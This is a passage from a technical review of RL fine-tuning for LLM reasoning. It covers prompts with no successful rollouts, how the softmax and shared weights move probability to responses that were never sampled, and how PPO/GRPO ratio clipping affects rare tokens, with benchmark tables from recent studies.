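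Average accuracy doesn't determine the share of all-fail groups. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *I-SDPO* that the share for a dataset is the average of (1 − p)ᴳ over its prompts, where p is the model's chance of solving the prompt with one response and G is the number of responses per group. If a model solves every prompt half the time, only about 0.0015% of groups of 16 fail entirely. If it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, 50% of groups fail entirely, though average accuracy is the same.

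### How common all-fail groups are in training

Yu and colleagues examined the log of a standard GRPO run that trained an unnamed model on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with groups of eight responses. In 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%), every response in the group received the same reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training, and they conclude that the problem does not naturally go away as the model trains. But their count combines all-fail and all-correct groups, and a model that improves produces more all-correct groups, so the rise could also reflect improvement.

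Other studies count only the prompts with no successful response. Agrawal and colleagues did so before and after one epoch (one pass through the training data) of GRPO. Their training settings use eight samples per prompt. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, and Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, drew 32 samples per prompt before training their models. Most of these figures are for versions of DAPO-MATH, a harder collection released with DAPO, a widely used GRPO variant.

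| Study | Model | Problems | Samples per prompt | Prompts with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 8 | 45.6%, then 39.9% after one epoch |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 8 | 41.7%, then 39.3% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 8 | 82.9%, then 78.2% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 8 | 79.2%, then 77.5% |
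| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-Math-14K | 32 | 46.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-Math-14K | 32 | 25.8% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH-17K | 32 | More than 50% |

One epoch of training lowered the shares by only two to six percentage points. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because length limits, sampling settings and dataset versions differ. Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, train the smaller model with a limit of 512 tokens per response, which probably makes some otherwise correct solutions fail.

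All-fail groups also waste computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, report that more than 35% of prompts had no successful rollout in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At that rate, getting a given number of prompts with at least one success requires a batch of about 1.5 times that many prompts.

Two variants of GRPO were also compared at a series of checkpoints, with each variant's test score divided by the better of the two scores. The correlation between this relative score and the share of prompts on which every sampled response failed was −0.86. A weaker model would both fail more often in training and do worse on the test, so the correlation doesn't show that these prompts cause low scores.

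### Filtering, stagnation and sudden first successes

DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and draws more prompts until the batch is full. The filter runs after generation, so the discarded rollouts still use compute, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out. The filter changes little for a hard prompt, because groups in which every response fails have no reward gradient anyway, and a group with one success stays in the batch.

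GRESO, another method described in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, reduces generation compute by skipping prompts that have recently been uninformative. This means hard prompts are sampled less often, and a rare first success takes longer to occur.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe hard prompts as staying unsolved for many steps and then abruptly becoming solved. To observe this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt at each step. They then returned to the checkpoint where these transitions peaked and continued training from it in two runs that differed only in the random sampling of rollouts.

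Zhu and colleagues tested each prompt with 64 rollouts and averaged the results over three runs. In one continuation, 120 training prompts went from no success to at least one, while 116 went the other way. In the other, the counts were about 118 and 103. The net gains were only about 4 and 15 prompts.

Many of these transitions may be sampling noise. A prompt with a constant success probability of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts. In two successive tests, it would appear to become solved 25% of the time and unsolved 25% of the time, even if the model did not change. Sampling noise may also affect the results of a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which an average of 14.86% of 696 unsolved prompts became solved over five continuations.

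Improvement can also be sudden after a first success. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one rollout succeeded by chance, and then rose quickly. GRPO's formula makes this plausible, because one success in 16 already gives the update almost half its maximum weight. The update also makes similar responses more likely, so the next success comes sooner.

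### Entropy bonuses and easy problems

Qu and colleagues also tested whether common methods of encouraging exploration help with hard problems. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. By the bound given earlier, the model could still have a success probability of up to 2.3% on such a problem. Its average pass@1 on the selected problems was 0.57%, so it could solve some of them, though rarely.

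Qu and colleagues combined a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The share of problems with no success in eight rollouts stayed close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose out of control early in the run and never recovered. Loosening the upper limit on the probability ratio also raised entropy, but the model did not solve meaningfully more problems.

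Training directly for pass@k made results worse as k increased. Like GRPO, this objective provides no training signal when every rollout fails, because its estimator gives each one a weight of zero. If one rollout succeeds, the estimator also gives the failures some positive weight to encourage variety. For example, with eight rollouts and k = 4, the success gets a weight of 0.5 and each failure gets 0.21. This narrows the difference between right and wrong responses, although the successful response is the most important one to reinforce.

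Skills learned on easier problems might also help with hard ones. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time. The table shows scores on the hard problems. The last two rows are for their own method, POPE, which adds versions of the hard problems that include the beginning of a solution.

| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
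| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% |
| 256 hard, with POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy, with POPE | 13.98% | 36.42% |

Ordinary GRPO on the hard problems alone raised pass@16 from 7% to 33%. Training on the model's own samples can therefore still work on a problem that the model failed in all 128 attempts. These scores are on the training problems, so memorized answers may account for part of the gain. But pass@16 also rose from 53.0% to 63.8% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition that was not in the training set.

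Mixing in easy problems reduced the gain on hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already yield rewards at the expense of progress on others. A simpler explanation is that a mixed training set has a smaller share of hard problems, so the model trains on them less often.

A two-problem experiment by Qu and colleagues suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation. They paired one hard problem with either a related or an unrelated easy one. The unrelated problem slowed progress on the hard one much more, although both easy problems were about equally easy for the base model and each pairing had the same number of problems. Adding easy problems still helped on AIME 2025, where pass@1 was 49.6% after training on hard problems alone and 61.9% with about 1,000 easy ones added.

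### Remedies and the premises they remove

The zero gradient depends on four conditions: the group contains a small, fixed number of rollouts, the baseline equals the reward of the failures, the verifier gives every failure the same reward, and the update uses only information from the model's own attempts at the bare prompt. Each remedy below removes one of these conditions.

Sampling more rollouts per visit makes a group more likely to contain a success. For a very hard prompt, doubling the group size roughly halves the number of visits needed, but each visit uses twice as many rollouts, so the expected total in the running example remains 10,000.

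Guo and colleagues trained on prompts that the base model had failed to solve in 32 samples, then measured average scores on four mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the base model's pass@32 was 46.7%. GRPO with eight rollouts lowered it to 44.8%, while GRPO with 16 raised it to 50.7%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@32 fell from 64.4% to 62.8% with eight rollouts and to 58.9% with 16, although pass@1 improved in both cases. More rollouts thus improved pass@1 more consistently than pass@32.

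Zhang, Han and colleagues sample eight rollouts per prompt, then add two at a time for each prompt without a success until a rollout succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the proportion of prompts with at least one success by 26%.

With a negative advantage, the update can lower the probability of failed responses even if the group contains no success. Zhu and colleagues found that failed responses showed more uncertainty near the beginning on prompts the model soon solved than on prompts that stayed unsolved. Their method, NAPO, therefore gives each response in an all-fail group an advantage between 0 and −1, with larger penalties for responses whose uncertainty is concentrated in the first fifth of the response.

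Compared with GRPO, NAPO raised pass@256 from 70.0% to 80.0% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, gains of three and two problems out of 30. Giving every failure an advantage of −0.1 scored 27 points below NAPO at k = 8 on AIME 2024, whereas ordinary GRPO, which applies no penalty when every response fails, scored only about five points below.

Penalizing failures has a basic weakness, Ding explains: it pushes probability away from the observed failures but never towards a success. The next section examines where that probability goes. Zhang, Han and colleagues nevertheless use a similar penalty. They estimate the success rate as if each prompt had one extra success and one extra failure, so eight failures give a baseline of 0.1 instead of zero. Their full method matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy with about half the computation, but it includes several other changes, so this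 result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

When every response in a group fails, giving some of them partial credit makes it possible to rank them again. VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, does this with a process reward model, a second model that scores individual reasoning steps. It uses the step scores only for all-fail groups and otherwise relies on the verifier. After training on MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% on MATH-500 with VeriGate and 39.8% with GRPO. Using step scores for every group lowered the result to 34.0%.

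The difference was larger when training used only the 2,969 MATH prompts that still had no successful response after an epoch of GRPO. VeriGate then scored 35.0% on MATH-500, and GRPO scored 20.0%. But the verifier's reward on the hard prompts stayed close to zero with either method, so partial credit improved the model's performance on other problems without producing many correct answers to the ones it trained on.

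**Responses and prefixes from another source.** Training can also use a known solution to produce successes that the model would rarely find alone. This can make hard prompts learnable, but the results are not evidence of what a model can learn from its own attempts alone.

In POPE, Qu and colleagues add a short prefix of a human-written solution to the prompt and ask the model to continue from it. They use the shortest prefix they tested that lets the base model succeed at least once, and train on equal numbers of prompts with and without prefixes. The model never has to imitate the prefix. Pass@16 on the original prompts rose to 42.5%, ten points above ordinary GRPO. Supervised training on the complete human solutions disrupted the model's own way of reasoning and gave only 12.4%.

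Ding instead fits a small, temporary set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the solutions of prompts whose groups fail entirely. The model with the adapter then attempts these prompts again, and its successes replace failed rollouts in the group. This made about 43% of all-fail groups usable. The final model doesn't include the adapter. Zhang, Ma and colleagues keep the failed responses but compare their token probabilities with those of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the correct solution. Using the teacher only on all-fail groups raised average accuracy on four sets of science questions from 56.7% with GRPO to 70.3%.

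POPE works only if learning carries over from prompts with a prefix to prompts without one. Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning models often revisit earlier steps. While continuing from a prefix, the model may return to ideas that it could also reach without the prefix, and learn how to finish from there. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase any part of the prefix. The model then solved more of the problems when given prefixes, but its pass@32 on the same problems without prefixes was lower than under the original instruction.

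## How responses that were never sampled still change in probability

A response that appears in no rollout adds no term to the gradient, but its probability can still change for two reasons. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering some of them raises others. All prompts also share the model's weights, so an update based on one prompt changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts.

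### Where the probability of a failed response goes

Suppose a policy chooses among three tokens, each with its own logit. The common token has a probability of 0.90, the occasional token 0.099 and the rare token 0.001. Training samples one token y, which fails and gets an advantage of −1, and then takes one step with a learning rate of 1. The logits change by

Δz(y) = −(1 − π(y)) for the failed token

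Δz(v) = π(v) for every other token v

If the sampled token succeeds and gets an advantage of +1, the signs are reversed. The table shows the probabilities after one step.

| Sampled token | Common | Occasional | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.00100 |
| Common, fails | 0.881 | 0.118 | 0.00108 |
| Occasional, fails | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00044 |
| Rare, fails | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.00016 |
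| Common, succeeds | 0.916 | 0.083 | 0.00092 |
| Occasional, succeeds | 0.599 | 0.399 | 0.00164 |

When the common token fails, the rare token's probability rises by about 8% and the occasional token's by about 19%. When the occasional token fails, the common token gains the lost probability, and the rare token loses more than half of its own. The rare token's logit still rises, but only by 0.001, compared with 0.9 for the common token.

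For small steps, a failure changes the log-probability of an unsampled token v in proportion to

π(v) + π(y) − Σᵤ π(u)²

The sum of the squared probabilities, 0.82 here, is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. When the common token is sampled, the rare token therefore gains probability only if the common token fails. The sign is reversed when the occasional token is sampled, so a success raises the rare token's probability by 64%, even though there is no evidence that the rare token is good.

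These gains and losses largely cancel over many samples. If all three tokens are wrong and get the same penalty, the average change in every logit is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the rare token is correct and training penalizes only failures, nine failures in ten raise its probability slightly and one in ten lowers it a lot. For small steps, its average relative gain per sample is 0.0018 times the step size, exactly what the slow softmax gradient gives. Penalizing all-fail groups therefore doesn'traise a rare correct response's probability any faster on average, at least when each response has its own logit.

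### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the most likely option the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they prove that penalizing a label always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other label. The effect on the remaining labels depends on the distribution. They tend to lose more probability when the distribution is sharply peaked and when the penalized label was already improbable.

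Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small experiment on 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then made seven classes likely and the rest improbable. Penalizing the most likely class moved its probability to other likely classes and left the improbable ones almost unchanged. Penalizing a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered that of all the others, including the other likely ones.

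They found the same pattern in language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed dataset to raise preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Every kind of response they tracked became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred responses. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The effect was weaker when they first trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that DPO no longer penalized improbable text. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained the standard way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

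In reinforcement learning, the policy itself samples the failed tokens, so most of them are probable. Penalizing the most probable token flattens the distribution, but the squeezing effect still occurs. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning for language models, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) includes GRPO among the methods whose updates push probabilities down. Training seldom samples a rare token, but when it does, the step is no smaller than for a probable token, because the probability ratio divides by the token's old probability. In the example above, a single failed sample of the rare token reduces the occasional token's probability by more than half.

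### Training only on failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from incorrect responses alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per prompt, using only the correct rollouts in one run and only the incorrect ones in another. Another run used both but gave correct rollouts a weight of 0.1.

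| Rollouts used | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| All, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| All, correct ones at weight 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on failures raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 percentage points, even though it never directly reinforced a correct response. With 256 samples per problem, the trained model scored the same as the base model on MATH and solved two more problems on AIME 2025. This is good evidence that penalizing incorrect responses can make a model more accurate without narrowing the range of problems it solves, but weak evidence that it extends that range.

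Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the softmax, which redistributes probability in a way that favours alternatives already fairly likely under the model. They conclude that training on failures refines existing knowledge and doesn't introduce entirely new behaviour. Their results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, support this reading. They turned off its thinking mode, in which it can reason at length. Training on failures then raised its MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. Training on correct rollouts alone brought no improvement.

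This explanation is incomplete because the two kinds of training have the same gradient on average. One maximizes the total probability of correct responses and the other minimizes the total probability of incorrect ones, and these totals add up to one. The difference in results must therefore come from what the average omits, such as the small number of rollouts, the weighting of responses by length and the use of several updates per batch.

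Prompts that the model already solves are a likely source of the difference. When every rollout is correct, training on correct rollouts still raises the probability of whichever responses were sampled and lowers that of other correct responses. These random gains can accumulate until a few responses dominate. Training on failures makes no update on such a prompt because there are no failed rollouts.

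### Concentration on the most probable token

In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) recorded the log-probabilities of the three most probable next tokens at every position in the rollouts and averaged them by rank. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the average for the top token rose to nearly 0, while the averages for the second and third fell below −8 and −10, which correspond to typical probabilities of less than 0.034% and 0.005%. Training only on correct rollouts concentrated probability on the top token even more, while training only on failures slowed the concentration but didn't stop it.

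The averages include many positions where only one token makes sense, such as the middle of a word, so they don't directly show how much choice is left where solution methods diverge.

Concentration at those positions matters because it makes rollouts more alike. If K rollouts reach the same position, the expected number of different next tokens among them is

Σᵥ (1 − (1 − π(v))ᴷ)

With 16 rollouts and the starting probabilities of the three-token example, this is 1.83. After the occasional token fails once, it is 1.26.

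Peng and colleagues propose CaSP, a method that deliberately raises the probability of tokens that were not sampled. For a correct response, it spreads a small part of the reinforcement over the three most probable tokens at a position. For an incorrect response, it increases the penalty by 10% only where the sampled token was the most probable one, since penalizing other tokens causes squeezing. It makes both changes only at the 20% of positions where the model is least certain.

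Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| Failures only | 39.5% | 80.3% |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered pass@128 from 75.9% to 71.6%, while CaSP reached 76.5%. CaSP raises the probability of unsampled tokens that are already likely, whether or not they lead to a correct answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that CaSP can't directly recover a useful token that ranks below the top few.

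They also found that relying mostly on penalties can fail. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B started with a pass@1 of 3.1%. GRPO raised this to 34.0%, but the method that gives correct rollouts a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 0.8%. On BBH, another reasoning benchmark, the same method lowered pass@1 from 42.4% to 15.4%. When almost every rollout fails, this method's updates mostly push the model away from wrong answers and give little weight to the few correct rollouts that could show which answers to make more likely.

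### How an update on one prompt changes another

The softmax links only responses to the same prompt. Ding notes that if every rollout for a prompt fails, GRPO can improve the model's responses to that prompt only through weights it shares with other prompts.

Suppose that training samples responses yᵢ to prompts xᵢ, with advantages Aᵢ. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights θ to

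θ′ = θ + η Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Now take any response y\* to any prompt x\*, whether training sampled it or not. For a small step, the change in its log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. (An inner product multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results.) Substituting the update gives

Δ log π(y\* | x\*) ≈ η Σᵢ Aᵢ ⟨ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), ∇ log π(y\* | x\*) ⟩

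*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) states this result for a single sampled response. The sum includes only sampled responses, but y\* doesn't have to be one of them. If making yᵢ more likely requires weight changes similar to those that make y\* more likely, the inner product is positive, and rewarding yᵢ also makes y\* more likely. If the changes are opposite, rewarding yᵢ makes y\* less likely.

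In the tabular model, which gives every response its own logit, the inner product is zero whenever the prompts differ. For two different responses to the same prompt, it is

Σᵤ π(u)² − π(yᵢ) − π(y\*)

which is the redistribution by the softmax described above. The claim that a prompt without a successful rollout can't improve is therefore right for the tabular model, apart from this redistribution. It doesn't carry over to a neural network, where gradients for different prompts generally overlap. The induction in the exact-zero proof overlooked the same sharing of weights.

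The probability of y\* isn't a factor in the formula, so the probability of a very rare response can change by as large a percentage as that of a common one. The percentage can be enormous for long responses. If an update raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 on average, a 10,000-token response becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely.

A policy with two prompts shows how this could help with the running example. Each prompt has one correct and one wrong response. The success probability starts at 50% on the easy prompt and 0.01% on the hard one. Because of shared weights, any change in the correct response's logit on the easy prompt causes a change 0.8 times as large on the hard prompt. Training only on the easy prompt until its success probability is 99% raises the correct response's logit by 4.6 on that prompt and by 3.7 on the hard one. The success probability on the hard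 prompt rises about fortyfold, to 0.4%. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts for the hard prompt contains a success rises from 0.16% to 6%, which makes direct training on that prompt much more practical.

If the overlap is −0.8 instead of 0.8, the same training lowers the success probability on the hard prompt about fortyfold. The formula does not include the reward of y\*, so the update is the same whether y\* is right or wrong. Shared weights make indirect learning possible, but it helps only if the rewarded solutions have something in common with the correct response that was never sampled.

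### Evidence of transfer between prompts

Ren and Sutherland measured this kind of transfer directly in supervised training, which amounts to giving every example an advantage of +1. They trained models on 5,000 prompt-answer pairs and, for some of the prompts, tracked the probability of an answer that belonged to a different prompt. This probability rose throughout training, although the data never paired that answer with that prompt. They suggest that this explains some of the false statements that models make after fine-tuning.

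In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from reinforcement learning about prompts with no initial success. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on one mathematics problem at a time, three problems in all, and sampled 16 responses to each of 28 candidate problems before and after training. The number of problems with no correct responses fell from 18 to 12, and correct responses rose from 37 to 128 out of 448.

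Most of this improvement was on problems that the model didn't train on. At the end, 43 of the correct responses were to the three training problems and 85 were to the other 25, more than twice the initial total for all 28. The first training problem already had six successes at the start, so at most two of the 18 unsolved problems were training problems. The net gain in solved problems therefore includes at least four that the model never trained on. Each problem was sampled only 16 times, so the model may already have been able to solve some of these. The problems also came from a collection organized into families of variants, and transfer between similar problems is easier than transfer to a new kind of problem.

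The later training also made the model worse at the first problem. The model solved that problem in all 16 attempts after training on it, but in only 11 after training on two more problems.

Training on a single problem can greatly change a model's performance on others. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), training a Qwen model on one problem raised its pass@1 on the test problems by as much as 50 percentage points. A gain that large probably comes more from a general habit, such as giving answers in the expected form, than from new mathematical knowledge. The effect also depends on how closely the problems are related, as the two-problem test by Qu and colleagues showed.

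Nguyen and colleagues looked for harmful transfer in a larger run by training models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracking a fixed set of responses that the base model had written to these problems. The average log-probability of the correct responses fell during training. They use the term negative interference for cases where learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. Across pairs of checkpoints, negative interference was strongly correlated with losses in pass@128.

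Their measure combines two effects, however. If c is the base model's correct mass on a prompt and c′ the trained policy's, the average change in the log-probability of the base model's correct responses is

log(c′/c) − KL(q_correct ‖ π_correct)

where q_correct and π_correct are the two models' distributions over correct responses only. The measure can therefore fall even when the model solves the problem more often, if training changes how it words its solutions. The correlation with pass@128 suggests that some of the decline was a real loss, but it doesn't show how much.

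Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and training gradually made the models abandon code, although code had initially been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on Minerva fell from 66.9% to 60.7%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the shift away from code.

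They then trained only on problems the model failed when it always chose the most probable token, and replaced the reverse KL penalty with a forward one. Pass@256 on Minerva rose to 71.7%. Since they changed both the problems and the penalty, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out the easy problems.

Ratio clipping, which acts on the tokens in the training batch, did little to limit these indirect changes. As training continued, the share of probability ratios outside the permitted range stayed stable for those tokens but grew steadily on the fixed set of base-model responses.

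## Probability-ratio clipping and rare tokens

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the rollouts. Clipping is meant to keep the two policies close until the next batch. Critics argue that the usual form of clipping especially limits probability increases for rare tokens, which would make it another obstacle to learning responses that the base model seldom produces.

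### The clipped objective

Let w be the probability ratio of a sampled token and A its advantage. For each token, PPO maximizes

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest end of the band. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. The effect on the token depends on the sign of the advantage and on the current ratio.

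| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes the token up | Pushes the token up | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Pushes the token down | Pushes the token down |

For example, if A is positive and w is 1.5, the minimum is 1.2A, a constant whose gradient is zero. If w is 0.5, the minimum is wA = 0.5A, which still depends on the policy, so the update can raise the token's probability again. Clipping therefore removes only gradients that would push the ratio further out of the band.

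The probability ratio can move past the clipping bound. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out that the clipped objective is constant beyond the bound, so it provides no gradient to bring the ratio back. A single large step can carry the ratio past the bound. In the tabular example given earlier, one success at a learning rate of 1 makes a rare response 2.7 times as likely. Clipping would not prevent this, because the ratio is still 1 when the optimizer computes the step. Updates on other tokens can also keep changing a token's probability after its own gradient has vanished.

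For the same reason, clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, or in fully on-policy training, which draws new rollouts for every update. *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman, 2026) notes that some GRPO implementations make only one pass over the data by default, which keeps the ratio at 1.

An exception occurs when the sampling and training engines compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, as described earlier. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting ratios vary most for improbable tokens. Clipping can therefore affect these tokens from the start if the ratio uses the sampler's probabilities.

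### The same band for rare and common tokens

With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the gradient that raises a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches this bound at 0.012. The bound has no effect on tokens that start above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because 1.2 times their starting probability is more than 1.

The difference remains when measured in logits. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 requires increasing its logit by about 0.18 relative to the others, whereas going from 0.8 to 0.96 requires an increase of 1.8. Within one batch, the clipping band therefore allows the common token's logit to rise about ten times as much as the rare token's.

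*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08, which can gain only 0.016 before it reaches the upper bound. Letting it gain 0.4 would require an ε of 5, which would leave common tokens with no upper limit.

The lower bound is also proportional to the starting probability, but it protects rare tokens. When rollouts containing a token fail, clipping removes the downward push on the token's probability once it falls to 0.8 times its starting value. This happens at 0.008 for a token that starts at 0.01 and at 0.72 for one that starts at 0.9, so the second token can lose 90 times as much probability before clipping takes effect.

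### Clipping compared with the wait for a sample

Suppose that each batch can raise a token's probability by at most a factor of 1.2. Going from 0.0001 to 0.5 is a 5,000-fold increase, which takes

ln 5,000 / ln 1.2 ≈ 46.7

or 47 rounds. With an upper bound of 1.28, it takes 35. This assumes that every round samples the token, gives it a positive advantage and moves it all the way to the bound.

The assumption that every round samples the token is far from true. If the token matters at only one position of one prompt, then at the start a group of 16 rollouts contains it in about one of every 625 visits to that prompt. Rare sampling and small updates also compound, because a smaller gain from one success means a longer wait for the next. The table adds up the expected waits until the token's probability reaches 0.5, and includes a bound from BandPO, explained below.

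| Limit on each successful round | Successful rounds needed | Expected visits to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 47 | 3,800 |
| Factor of 1.28 | 35 | 2,900 |
| BandPO with δ = 0.05 | 5 | 630 |

In this idealized case, the tighter bound makes the whole process about six times as long as the wait for the first success. But no change to the bound can shorten that first wait, which is already longer than most training runs allow. Sampling is therefore the main obstacle for a method that depends on one rare token at one position. Qu and colleagues likewise found that loosening the upper bound hardly helped on hard problems.

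Clipping matters more for tokens that recur in many contexts, such as a word that begins a check of earlier work. In a training step with 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or about five million tokens, a word with an average probability of 0.0001 would appear about 500 times. Samples of the word would not be scarce, so clipping could be what limits how fast it becomes more common.

Even then, the bound matters only if updates are large enough to reach it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training. For most tokens in most updates, the step size limits the change before clipping does.

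### Which tokens lose their gradient

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with an upper bound of 1.28 on the probability ratio and recorded which tokens clipping affected. Most of these tokens had a probability below 0.15 when sampled, and many occurred where the model was uncertain about the next token. Removing both bounds for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training reward rise much faster.

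They then removed one bound at a time for these rare tokens. Without the upper bound, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly any faster. Without the lower bound, reward rose much faster at first, then fell as entropy collapsed. With both bounds removed, training was fast and stable.

These results only partly support the idea that clipping slows learning by limiting probability increases for rare tokens in successful responses. Early learning was faster mostly because training could suppress rare tokens in failed responses more strongly. The upper bound mainly affected whether alternatives remained available.

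Li and colleagues counted how often the upper bound removed the gradient of tokens with probability below 0.2. With symmetric bounds, these cases made up about 20% of all clipping on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and up to 60% during the first 50 steps, when entropy was falling fastest. This timing is consistent with their explanation that clipping contributes to the fall in entropy, but doesn't establish it.

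### Raised and probability-aware bounds

DAPO, released in 2025, raises the upper bound to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. This change, known as Clip-Higher, lets a rare token's probability increase slightly more, but the allowed increase is still proportional to that probability.

BandPO instead limits how much the whole distribution over next tokens can change. It considers every distribution within a KL divergence of δ from the old policy and finds the highest and lowest probability that any of them gives the sampled token. To reach either extreme, all other tokens must keep their relative proportions, which reduces the calculation to one unknown. If the token goes from p to p′, the two bounds are the solutions of

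p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) = δ

With δ = 0.05, BandPO allows a token's probability to rise from 0.01 to about 0.078, or from 0.0001 to about 0.049, but from 0.9 only to about 0.97. So it is much looser than ordinary clipping for rare tokens and stricter for common ones.

Li and colleagues compared these bounds on four models. They also tested a relaxed version of BandPO that keeps the wide bounds for rare tokens but makes the bounds for common tokens as wide as Clip-Higher's. The table shows average pass@32 on three mathematics competitions.

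| Model | Symmetric bounds | Clip-Higher | BandPO, δ = 0.05 | Relaxed BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.4% | 58.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.6% | 40.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.0% | 67.5% | 67.9% | 66.0% |

Clip-Higher improved three of the four models. Its largest gain, eight points on the three-billion-parameter model, came mostly from AIME 2025, where pass@32 rose from 8.8% to 23.9%, an increase of between four and five problems out of 30. The smallest model's run with symmetric clipping collapsed around step 340, so it is a weak baseline.

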